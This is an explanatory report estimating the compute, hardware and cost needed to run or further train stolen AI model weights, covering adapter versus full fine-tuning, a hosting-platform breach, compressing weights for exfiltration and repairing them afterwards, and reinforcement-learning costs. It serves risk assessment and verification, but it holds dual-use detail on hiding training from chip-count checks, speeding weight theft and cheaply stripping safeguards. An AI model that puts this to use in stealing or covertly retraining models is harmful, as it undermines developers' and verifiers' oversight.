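# The compute needed to fine-tune or further train stolen AI model weights

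## What a thief holds and how the compute is counted

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines them as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then run such an "open-weight" model on private hardware, adjust it or remove its safeguards. Others keep them closed. Anthropic's customers, for example, send their requests to a system that the company oversees, and the company can ban the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do roughly what anyone can do with an open-weight model.

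The thief can then run the stolen model, using it as it is to produce output, or extend it, training it further by any method to change or raise its abilities. The lightest method trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of new weights added alongside the frozen originals. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Continued pre-training gives the model more text to predict, which is how its training began. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

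People who assess the risk of theft, or who would have to verify a limit on AI training, need to know how much hardware running or extending a stolen model ties up, for how long, and whether an outsider could tell the two apart. Developers now put a growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning (RL), and it isn't clear whether this makes extending a model easier or harder to distinguish from running it. Large RL runs occupy many chips for weeks, which should make extending easier to notice. But much of the work in those runs consists of the model generating text, which is also what it does when someone is only running it.

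### What the file contains and what it lacks

The forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* covers the hard case of an unreleased model whose design only the developer knows. One reply pointed out that the file lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its layers) with their sizes and probably with helpful names, so a thief could guess much of the layout from the tensors' size and order. The file may well not state which activation function the model uses, the simple formula that transforms values between layers. If the developer used a standard one throughout, a thief could try the common candidates and keep the one that gave the best results.

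Another, more pessimistic reply estimated that reconstruction would take between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. It cited Google's Gemma model as an example, which took outsiders a fair amount of effort to get working properly even though they had a paper and a faulty implementation. The upper figure is a guess with no derivation. The same reply called the scenario unrealistic, since thieves who can reach the weights can probably reach important parts of the code too. Any reconstruction would take engineering time rather than compute, and it would be needed to run the model as well as to train it further.

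Other gaps matter only to someone who wants to train the model further. One is the missing optimizer state. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, typically keeps two running averages for every weight. Without them, a thief can't resume the developer's run exactly where it stopped. This is a small loss because a new run starts the averages at zero and rebuilds them early on. People who fine-tune open-weight models routinely do this, since the published files normally omit the averages too.

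The training data is a bigger gap. The thief has to supply text for continued pre-training, and worked examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate them. The developer's training code matters less if the model has a common design, since free software exists for training such models, and more if the design is unusual or the training has to run across hundreds of chips. Reinforcement learning also needs scored task environments, which are collections of tasks, each with a program or model that marks the attempts. The stolen weights keep the abilities that the developer's environments produced, but the thief doesn't get the environments and would have to build or find others.

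### Thefts on the public record

The closest recent case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts and trains models for other firms. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), it has more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and the software maker Notion. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It initially reported that the intruder had accessed secrets (passwords and access keys) from customers' evaluation jobs, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

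An update on 9 November partly retracted that. Fireworks had since found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for "a limited set of accounts", as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Claims Journal ties this finding to the early-October intrusion. Greig (2026) describes a second intrusion in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 23 October, attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later they used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own workload there, which exposed more customer data.

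The company's English statement mentions only "incomplete models". Two reports in Chinese, 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, refer to incomplete model *weights*, which is a natural reading because a model on a training platform is mostly weights. The statement doesn't specify whether the intruders copied the models or merely had access to them, how large the models were, or whether "incomplete" describes a half-trained model or a partial file.

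The customers who came forward described other losses. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) lists chat transcripts. Cursor lost records of coding sessions, archived code and support data, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Uber lost drivers' licence details. None of these reports mentions a model. Notion had been using Fireworks to serve open-weight models, and if the affected accounts did something similar, the incomplete models may have been customised versions of files that anyone can download. In that case the intruders gained little beyond the customers' tuning. This is conjecture, and Fireworks has not said whether it is true.

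Fireworks describes the attack as part of a wave of what Google's investigators call LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. According to Greig, Google found that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations. Such criminals want to run models at someone else's expense. There is no public evidence that anyone trained the incomplete models further.

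Outsiders have previously been able to access private models on shared platforms. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers from the security company Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core and gained access to customers' models, datasets and code. The researchers were testing the platforms' defences and reported the flaws, which the platforms then fixed.

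There is no publicly known case of anyone further training a stolen frontier model at scale. Evidence about the compute needed has to come from lawful, documented projects in which developers trained their own weights or weights that another organisation had released. These projects are a fair guide to the compute a thief would need, because training takes the same computation whoever owns the weights. They are a worse guide to the rest of the work, since a lawful team has documentation and often the original developer's help.

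### From tokens to FLOP

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.) Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Two rules of thumb connect tokens to FLOP:

- running: FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
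- training: FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 is there because, for each token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training begins with the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that calculates how the error would change with each weight. The backward pass also calculates how the error would change with each intermediate value, so that it can continue into the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add about 4 operations to the original 2.

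Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the rules undercount the compute for very long documents and long chains of reasoning. They are still good enough for estimates where other quantities are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Many large models now consist of many parallel parts and route each token to only a few of them. The weights a token passes through are called the active parameters, and their number determines how much computation that token requires. The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, because every part must be available in case the next token uses it.

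Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a convenient reference for size because its parameter count is public, unlike those of most closed frontier models. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token. Running it takes 2 × 32 billion, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰, FLOP per token, and training it takes 6 × 32 billion, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹. Compute per token is proportional to active parameters, so a stolen model with three times as many would need three times the compute per token for both running and training.

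### From FLOP to chip-hours and money

FLOP are hard to picture, and nobody rents them. Chip time is the more practical quantity, and the common unit for it is the H100-hour, one Nvidia H100 chip working for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion for the research institute Epoch AI:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

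cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. They also assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

They attribute the lower figure for reinforcement learning to its heavy use of inference (generating text), which uses the chips less efficiently. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. During inference, the model must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the weights again each time. An H100 can carry out roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. A 16-bit weight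 takes up two bytes and is used in only two operations per token, so a chip generating a single reply leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Generating many replies at once helps up to a point, because each fetched weight is then used for all of them. A model that routes tokens to different parts of itself needs an especially large number of simultaneous replies, because each part processes only a small fraction of the tokens. In reinforcement learning, some attempts also run much longer than others, and chips may sit idle until the last ones finish.

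The table converts 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough to train the reference model on about 5.2 billion tokens. The table has two rows for reinforcement learning because the article gives a range of 5 to 20% in its main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix that describes the simulation.

| Work | Utilisation | H100-hours per 10²¹ FLOP | Cost at $1.50–3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning | 15–35% | 800–1,870 | $1,200–5,600 |
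| RL, main text of Denain and Wu | 5–20% | 1,400–5,620 | $2,100–16,900 |
| RL, appendix of Denain and Wu | 1–10% | 2,810–28,100 | $4,200–84,300 |

Denain and Wu do not reconcile the two RL ranges. The gap matters mostly at the pessimistic end, where using 1% instead of 5% changes the answer by a factor of five. The 5 to 20% range is the better default for a well-organised run, but a poorly organised one can fall to the appendix's 1%.

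Other adjustments would lower the chip-hours. Denain and Wu chose their ranges for the H800, which matches the H100 in peak speed but has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth, and they say they set utilisation below their usual assumption for that reason. A competent team with H100s might achieve somewhat higher utilisation. Training with 8-bit numbers raises the peak speed to 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in their figures, which would cut the chip-hours by about a third at equal utilisation.

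The formula also counts only a single successful run. Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, by Denain and Wu's estimate, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest included spending on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Naively applying those shares to a thief would multiply the estimated compute by roughly four to ten.

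That is probably too harsh for a modest fine-tune, since the methods are in the open literature and the companies' budgets also had to cover inventing the models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less exploration. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from only three companies. The chip-hours for a final run are best treated as a minimum. How far a real project would exceed it depends a lot on whether the team has done this kind of work before.

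### What running alone takes

Memory determines the smallest machine that can run the reference model. Its 1.04 trillion weights take up 1,040 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 520 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version usually loses some quality if the developer did not train the model for that precision. The common H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 8-bit version would completely fill 13 of them, and the 4-bit version needs seven.

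Neither count leaves enough room for the model's working memory, which holds the text of every conversation in progress and grows as conversations get longer. Servers also usually have eight chips each. In practice, the 4-bit model therefore needs one server, which leaves 120 GB free, and the 8-bit model needs two linked servers, which leave 240 GB free.

The pair of servers is a reasonable baseline. At peak speed, its sixteen chips would perform 1.37 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, enough for 21 billion tokens at 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, but no real machine comes near that. Denain and Wu give no separate range for plain text generation, but their RL range can be used instead, since generation is what lowers it. At 5 to 20% of peak, the servers would produce between 1.1 and 4.3 billion tokens a day. The lower end is more believable, and even that assumes they handle many conversations at once. At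 the appendix's 1 to 10%, they would produce 0.2 to 2.1 billion.

A billion tokens a day is enough for about 230 simultaneous conversations around the clock, at 50 tokens a second each. Renting the chips would cost $580 to $1,150 a day, or very roughly a dollar per million tokens. A thief who only wants to run a model of this size for a small group, with no paying customers, needs hardware that would fit in a single rack.

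Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as generation, but the difference in chip time is smaller because training uses the chips more efficiently. At the low end of the two utilisation ranges, 15% for training and 5% for generation, an H100-hour covers 2.8 million tokens of either. At the high end, it covers 6.5 million tokens of training or 11 million of generation. Counting only compute, the same sixteen chips could train the reference model on 1 to 2.5 billion tokens a day. However, they don't have enough memory for full fine-tuning, which needs several times as much as running the model.

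## Supervised fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model, by adapter and in full

The usual way around that memory limit is to train a low-rank adapter instead, using a 2021 method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A machine that can run the stolen model can often train an adapter for it too.

### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large rectangular grids of numbers. A layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and multiplying that list by a matrix gives a new list. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the matrix. An adapter keeps the matrix W as it was and adds a correction:

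W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices. A W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million weights. For this W, at a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 8,000 columns, so it condenses the incoming list of 8,000 numbers to 16. B has 8,000 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back to 8,000. Together A and B have 256,000 weights, 0.4% as many as W, and training changes only these. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

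A rank-16 adapter can change a layer only through those 16 numbers. That is enough if fine-tuning needs to make only a simple change. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review of the method, gives this assumption as the hypothesis behind LoRA. Taken literally, the hypothesis looks doubtful. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that an adapter would need 10 to 100 times the typical rank to capture 90% of the variation in the changes that full fine-tuning makes. But a simpler change might still work just as well, and the comparisons below suggest that it usually does for small datasets.

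After training, the owner can multiply B by A and add the result to W. The adapted model has the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes this option for Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2.5. It also describes a second option, in which many adapters share one copy of the base weights. Each extra adapter then costs almost nothing to host, so someone with a single stolen model could keep dozens of specialised versions on the same machine.

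### Why adapters save memory more than compute

Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2 of which are used to calculate how each weight should change. An adapter run skips that calculation for the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the US AI company Thinking Machines, counts the operations for an N × N matrix. Full training takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token, while training an adapter of rank R takes 2N² + 6NR, where 6NR is for the adapter's two thin matrices. Each step is two FLOP, so an adapter run takes 4 + 12R/N FLOP per weight. In the example above, that is 4.02 FLOP instead of 6.

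The saving can't be much larger, because the error must still pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in the lower layers. For the reference model, adapter training takes about 1.28 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, twice as much as generating a token and two thirds as much as full fine-tuning.

The difference in memory is much larger. Full fine-tuning ordinarily needs about 16 bytes per weight. The 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which records how the weight should change to reduce the error, takes 2 more. Developers usually also keep a 32-bit copy of each weight (4 bytes), since 16 bits can't register very small changes. The optimizer's two running averages take 4 bytes each. For 1.04 trillion weights this comes to 16.6 TB, which would fill the memory of 208 H100s. The chips also have to hold the activations, the intermediate values from the forward pass that the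 backward pass uses again, so the total is higher. The model uses only 3% of its weights for any one token, but this doesn't reduce the memory needed, because a batch of training text sends tokens to nearly all of its parts.

Published set-ups are consistent with this estimate. NVIDIA used 256 H100s to measure the speed of pre-training Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, which has the same number of parameters. Those chips have 20.5 TB of memory in total, which would leave 15 GB per chip for activations if training takes 16 bytes per weight. The recipe in *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, written for NVIDIA's training software, also runs on 256 H100s. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs* lists 256 H100s for two other large open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and 64 for the smaller MiniMax-M2.5 and Step-3.5-Flash.

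Ordinary full training takes two hundred chips, but a team short of chips can get by with fewer. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) explain how their company, Applied Compute, fine-tunes all of K3's weights. The AI chips hold the 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each. The other values needed for training sit in the servers' ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful. These originally took 12 bytes per weight: 4 for the precise copy, 4 for the two running averages (stored here in 16 bits each) and 4 for gradients arriving from the chips. The company eliminated nearly all of the last 4 bytes by sending the gradients over in small portions.

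With the same layout, the reference model's weights would fill 26 H100s, and the servers would need a little over 8 TB of ordinary memory. Gradients in transit and activations might double or triple the number of chips, but the total would still be in the dozens, compared with hundreds for ordinary training. Activations can use a lot of memory. In Feng and Bertoncini's first version, computing a single formula in K3 took more than 100 GB per chip when each chip handled about 100,000 tokens, and rewriting it saved about 90 GB. Together, their changes reduced the number of chips needed for one copy of the training job by about 40%. They used the system to train a coding agent for 50 steps in under a day, but their post doesn't give the number of chips.

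Training an adapter takes 16 bytes per weight only for the adapter's own weights. An adapter with a billion weights, about 0.1% of the reference model's total, takes up 16 GB. The frozen weights need no gradients or averages and can stay at 4 bits, or 520 GB. The whole job therefore fits on one server with eight H100s, although the remaining 100 GB or so for activations is tight. Fireworks AI likewise describes the difficulty for K2.5 as fitting the frozen model on one server when training an adapter, and as spreading a trillion weights and their training state over a cluster when training in full.

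The developers of the free tool KTransformers combined it with other software to train adapters for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on a still smaller machine, with two to four consumer graphics cards and most of the model in ordinary memory. They list the requirements as 70 GB of graphics memory and 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. The ordinary memory comes to almost exactly 2 bytes for each of the 671 billion weights, so the reference model would presumably need about 2.1 TB. Such a machine is slow, but the developers report useful results within hours on small jobs.

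Verifiers can't detect adapter training by counting chips, because a server that can run a stolen model of this size is also big enough to train adapters for it. Full fine-tuning needs a visibly larger cluster, although how much larger depends on how much of the work a team is willing to move into ordinary memory.

### What the training costs

The table applies the conversion from the previous section to jobs of three sizes. A hundred million tokens is 100,000 worked examples of 1,000 tokens each, a generous dataset for teaching a model one kind of task. A billion tokens is a million such examples. A trillion tokens is about 6% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2.

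| Job on the reference model | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours at 15–35% utilisation | Cost at $1.50–3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10–24 | $15–72 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 154–360 | $230–1,080 |
| Continued pre-training | 1 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 154,000–360,000 | $230,000–1.1 million |

These figures are proportional to the number of tokens processed, so training on the same dataset three times triples them. Using NVIDIA's count of 32.86 billion active parameters for K2.5 would raise each figure by only 3%.

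Utilisation matters a lot more. The start-up Workshop Labs trained Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, on one server with eight H200s. These chips compute as fast as H100s but have 141 GB of memory each. According to addiefoote8, who presented the work on the forum Hacker News, the team raised the training speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second. A single server doesn't have enough memory for full training, so these speeds must be for adapters.

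At 6,660 tokens a second, a run on 100 million tokens takes about four hours, or 33 chip-hours. Utilisation at that speed is 11%, somewhat below the range in the table. At 125 tokens a second, the same run would take nine days and nearly 1,800 chip-hours. The 53-fold improvement came from software. Both speeds are the team's own measurements. The team planned to publish its code after safety evaluations, and once such code is public, an outsider no longer has to start from the slow version.

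In NVIDIA's benchmark, full training of Kimi K2 ran at 924 tokens a second per H100, or about 300 H100-hours per billion tokens, which is well inside the table's range but towards the upper end. The same software trained DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at 1,002 tokens a second per chip on 256 chips and 865 on 1,024, or roughly 280 and 320 H100-hours per billion tokens. These benchmarks measure steady running and leave out start-up, crashes and failed attempts, so a real fine-tune would take more H100-hours per billion tokens.

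At NVIDIA's speed, 256 H100s could fine-tune the reference model on a billion tokens in 70 minutes. Moving files would take a noticeable part of the job. Feng and Bertoncini found that saving the complete training state of K3, about 28 TB, could take 75 to 90 minutes on shared storage before they sped it up. The reference model's state would be a bit over a third of that size, so an unimproved save would take about half an hour. The hard part for a thief would be getting a few hundred well-connected chips, since the run would need them for barely an afternoon. Continued pre-training on a trillion tokens would occupy the same 256 chips for seven weeks.

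A thief would probably need more than one attempt. The main setting to get right is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Biderman and colleagues found that adapter training is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning, adapters worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. Ten trial runs of the adapter job at Workshop Labs' speed would take only about 330 chip-hours, or about two days on one server.

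### When an adapter is good enough

A thief needs the large cluster only if an adapter cannot do the same job as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. It trained on one dataset of general instructions and another of reasoning examples, and tried a range of learning rates for every combination because a poorly chosen rate can make either method look worse than it is. On the small and medium datasets typical of fine-tuning, high-rank adapters reduced the prediction error as quickly as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind when they ran out of capacity.

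Rough arithmetic shows where that point might lie for the reference model. Thinking Machines cites research suggesting that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and it estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token. An adapter with a billion weights could then store about 2 billion bits, which is twenty times the information in 100 million tokens, twice that in a billion tokens, and a five-hundredth of that in a trillion. By this estimate, the adapter would have ample capacity for the first job in the table, probably enough for the second and far too little for the third. The estimate is crude, because useful learning doesn't require memorising the text completely, as the 1 bit per token assumes, and 2 bits per weight is a maximum reached only after very long training. Thinking Machines treats the required capacity as an open question.

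How closely adapters match full fine-tuning also depends on where they are placed. The original LoRA paper put them only on the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that this works noticeably worse than putting them on the other large matrices, which hold most of the weights, even when the number of trained weights is the same. It also found that adapters lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning as the batch (the set of examples the model processes between weight updates) grew, whatever the adapters' rank. Keeping hundreds of chips busy at once requires large batches, so adapter training suits small machines better than big clusters.

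Later tests mostly support these findings. A small independent replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, used the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B and also found that adapters match full fine-tuning when data is scarce. It confirmed that the best learning rate for adapters is about ten times that for full fine-tuning, a rule that reduces the number of trial runs. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several supposedly improved versions on the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3-1B. The largest differences were 1.67 percentage points on mathematics and 2.15 on code, and the best method changed with the rank, so a thief would gain little from the more complex versions.

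The less favourable results come mainly from older work, which *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* summarises. Across more than 100 tasks on the small model T5-base, adapters scored 1.96 points lower on average than full fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, Biderman and colleagues found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap when the model learned from worked examples, but not in continued pre-training. This fits Thinking Machines' account quite well, since an adapter would run out of capacity first in continued pre-training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also repeats a 2022 criticism that early studies claiming parity often chose the best version of a model using the same data on which they reported its score, which inflates the score.

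None of these comparisons involved a model close to a trillion parameters. The one model in Thinking Machines' tests that routes tokens to separate parts had 30 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth of the reference model's size. There is no obvious reason for the pattern to reverse in larger models, but researchers have not yet settled on the best way to attach adapters to hundreds of separate parts.

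Adapters did even better in reinforcement learning. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning. Such a small adapter can be enough because the usual methods score each attempt once, at the end, and a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. One experiment gave an eight-billion-parameter model about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it had at most 320,000 bits to learn. Its rank-1 adapter had three million weights, more than enough to hold that information.

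Thinking Machines predicts, but has not tested, that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 5.3 million attempts. The argument also depends on the reinforcement learning method, because one that teaches the model to predict what happens during a task could draw far more information from each attempt. But if the result holds for large models, a thief could do reinforcement learning without the memory that full fine-tuning needs, and the number of attempts would determine the size of the project.

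### What this kind of training changes

A hundred million tokens is 1/155,000 of the text used to pre-train Kimi K2. Fine-tuning on that much text mostly changes how a model uses what it learned in pre-training. The KTransformers developers tested their adapters on dialogue in a set style, translations with a more Western tone and medical questions, all typical uses. A company might also teach a model to fill in its forms or write in its house style. Removing a model's safeguards takes no more compute than this. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual label for models altered to stop refusing requests.

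Fine-tuning can also improve a narrow skill, especially one that was rare in the original training text, but it seldom makes a model more capable overall. At 1 bit per token, even a billion tokens contain only about 125 MB of information, and many of the worked examples will repeat things the model already does well. Adding a broad body of knowledge takes continued pre-training, which the coding company Cursor did with another company's weights.

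*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* provides some evidence that models that learn instructions through adapters stay closer to their original knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the new examples more closely. Adapters would therefore suit a thief, who presumably wants to keep the abilities the model was stolen for.

### Repairing weights compressed for theft

Fine-tuning could also help with the theft itself. A trillion weights take up about 2 TB at 16 bits each, and sending that much data out of a data centre takes time and may attract attention. A thief could compress the weights so heavily that the model barely works, then restore it by fine-tuning. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open-weight models.

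The method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries from a shared list, which saves space but introduces errors. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently while compressed, but a thief can expand the weights to full size after the theft and train them without restriction. Repairing the errors in Qwen2-1.5B took a billion tokens of general text and worked examples, compared with seven trillion tokens for its pre-training. Repairing Qwen2-7B took only 50 million.

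The table shows the results. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU after repair | Loss after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | uncompressed | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
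| Qwen2-7B | uncompressed | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 |

Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam. A leading compression method designed for running models efficiently left the same model at chance with about the same number of bits. Brown and colleagues also trained randomly initialised weights on the same billion tokens, and the resulting model scored 25.6%, no better than guessing. The repaired model's knowledge therefore came from the stolen weights rather than the extra training.

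The exam score overstates how well the repair worked. At 1.15 bits the loss rose by 0.41, so on average the model gave the correct next token about two thirds as much probability as before. The larger model lost five points even at 3 bits. It was repaired with a twentieth as much data, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to repair or just need more training.

Brown and colleagues give a range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression. The lower figure is slightly generous, because going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The upper figure relies on Llama-3-70B, whose weights changed very little under extreme compression, but Brown and colleagues didn't run full evaluations to see whether the model still worked. Their estimate that a theft could take days instead of months assumes half a bit per weight, and at roughly that level the smaller model lost eight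 points on the exam. The gain is also smaller if the thief can take a 4-bit version. For the reference model, compression to 1.15 bits per weight would reduce 520 GB to about 150 GB.

Nobody has published a repair of a frontier-size model, so the compute it would need is hard to estimate. If repair takes the same share of the pre-training text as it did in the smaller model's run, the reference model would need 2.2 billion tokens, or 340 to 790 H100-hours. If the training needed grows with the number of weights instead, scaling up from the same run gives nearly 700 billion tokens, or 107,000 to 250,000 H100-hours. Either amount is far less than the 2.4 to 5.6 million H100-hours needed to repeat Kimi K2's original training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Almost anyone who can rent a cluster for a few hours could do the repair if the first estimate is right, but it would take weeks if the second is.

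A thief who compressed the weights this heavily would have to train the model before getting much use from it. If that training changes every weight, as continued pre-training normally does, the thief would need the larger cluster that full fine-tuning requires, even if they only wanted to run the model.

Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark that could help an owner identify a stolen model and trace where and when it was taken. It hides a 128-bit code in small changes to the weights. The code remained fully readable after fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, about a hundredth as many as in the adapter job in the cost table. They didn't test whether someone could remove the watermark on purpose.

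## DeepSeek-R1: an openly costed reasoning run

The compute needed for a reinforcement learning (RL) run depends mainly on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are. The Chinese company DeepSeek is one of the few developers that have published those numbers for a large run.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3-Base, its own pre-trained model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Reinforcement learning alone turned V3-Base into R1-Zero, and a further series of training stages, again starting from V3-Base, produced R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The same team published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature in September 2025. An outside estimate of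 the cost, already circulating by then, was several times too high.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). R1-Zero's training repeated this cycle about 650 times:

1. The system draws 512 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program can check.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, or 8,192 in total. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and to 65,536 towards the end.
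3. Programs score the answers. In mathematics they compare the final result with the known one, and in programming they run the code against tests. Answers in the required format earn an extra reward.
4. The system compares each answer's score with the scores of the other 15 answers to the same question.
5. The system splits the 8,192 answers into 16 batches of 512 and updates the weights once for each batch.
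6. The new weights go back to the software that generates answers.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each answer a number called its advantage:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, although generating the answers took just as much compute. RL therefore needs the least compute when the model can already solve some of the questions some of the time.

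GRPO limits how far the updates move the model in two ways. By the sixteenth update, the model has changed from the version that wrote the answers, so GRPO compares how likely each answer is under the new and old versions and limits the effect of large differences. It also applies a small penalty when the model drifts from an older copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 updates. PPO, an earlier method, also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict scores. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and compute the second model would need.

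R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total.

### Where the FLOP and the chip time go

By the rules of thumb used so far, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. The penalty for drifting from the older copy of the model adds another 2, because that copy also has to process every answer. Scoring by fixed rules takes almost no AI-chip time, although running code against tests can be slow. DeepSeek scored answers while the chips did other work to avoid most of that delay.

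An RL run therefore takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated. Generation accounts for a fifth of those FLOP but a much larger share of the chip time, because chips run further below their peak speed when they generate answers (the table assumes 3% of peak) than when they process finished ones (25%).

| Part of the cycle | FLOP per active parameter per token | Share of FLOP | Assumed utilisation | Share of chip time |
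|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 2 | 20% | 3% | 68% |
| Processing them with the older copy | 2 | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| Updating the weights | 6 | 60% | 25% | 24% |

Overall utilisation is about 10%, in the middle of the 5 to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL. Generation would take at least half of the chip time unless its own utilisation rose above about 6%.

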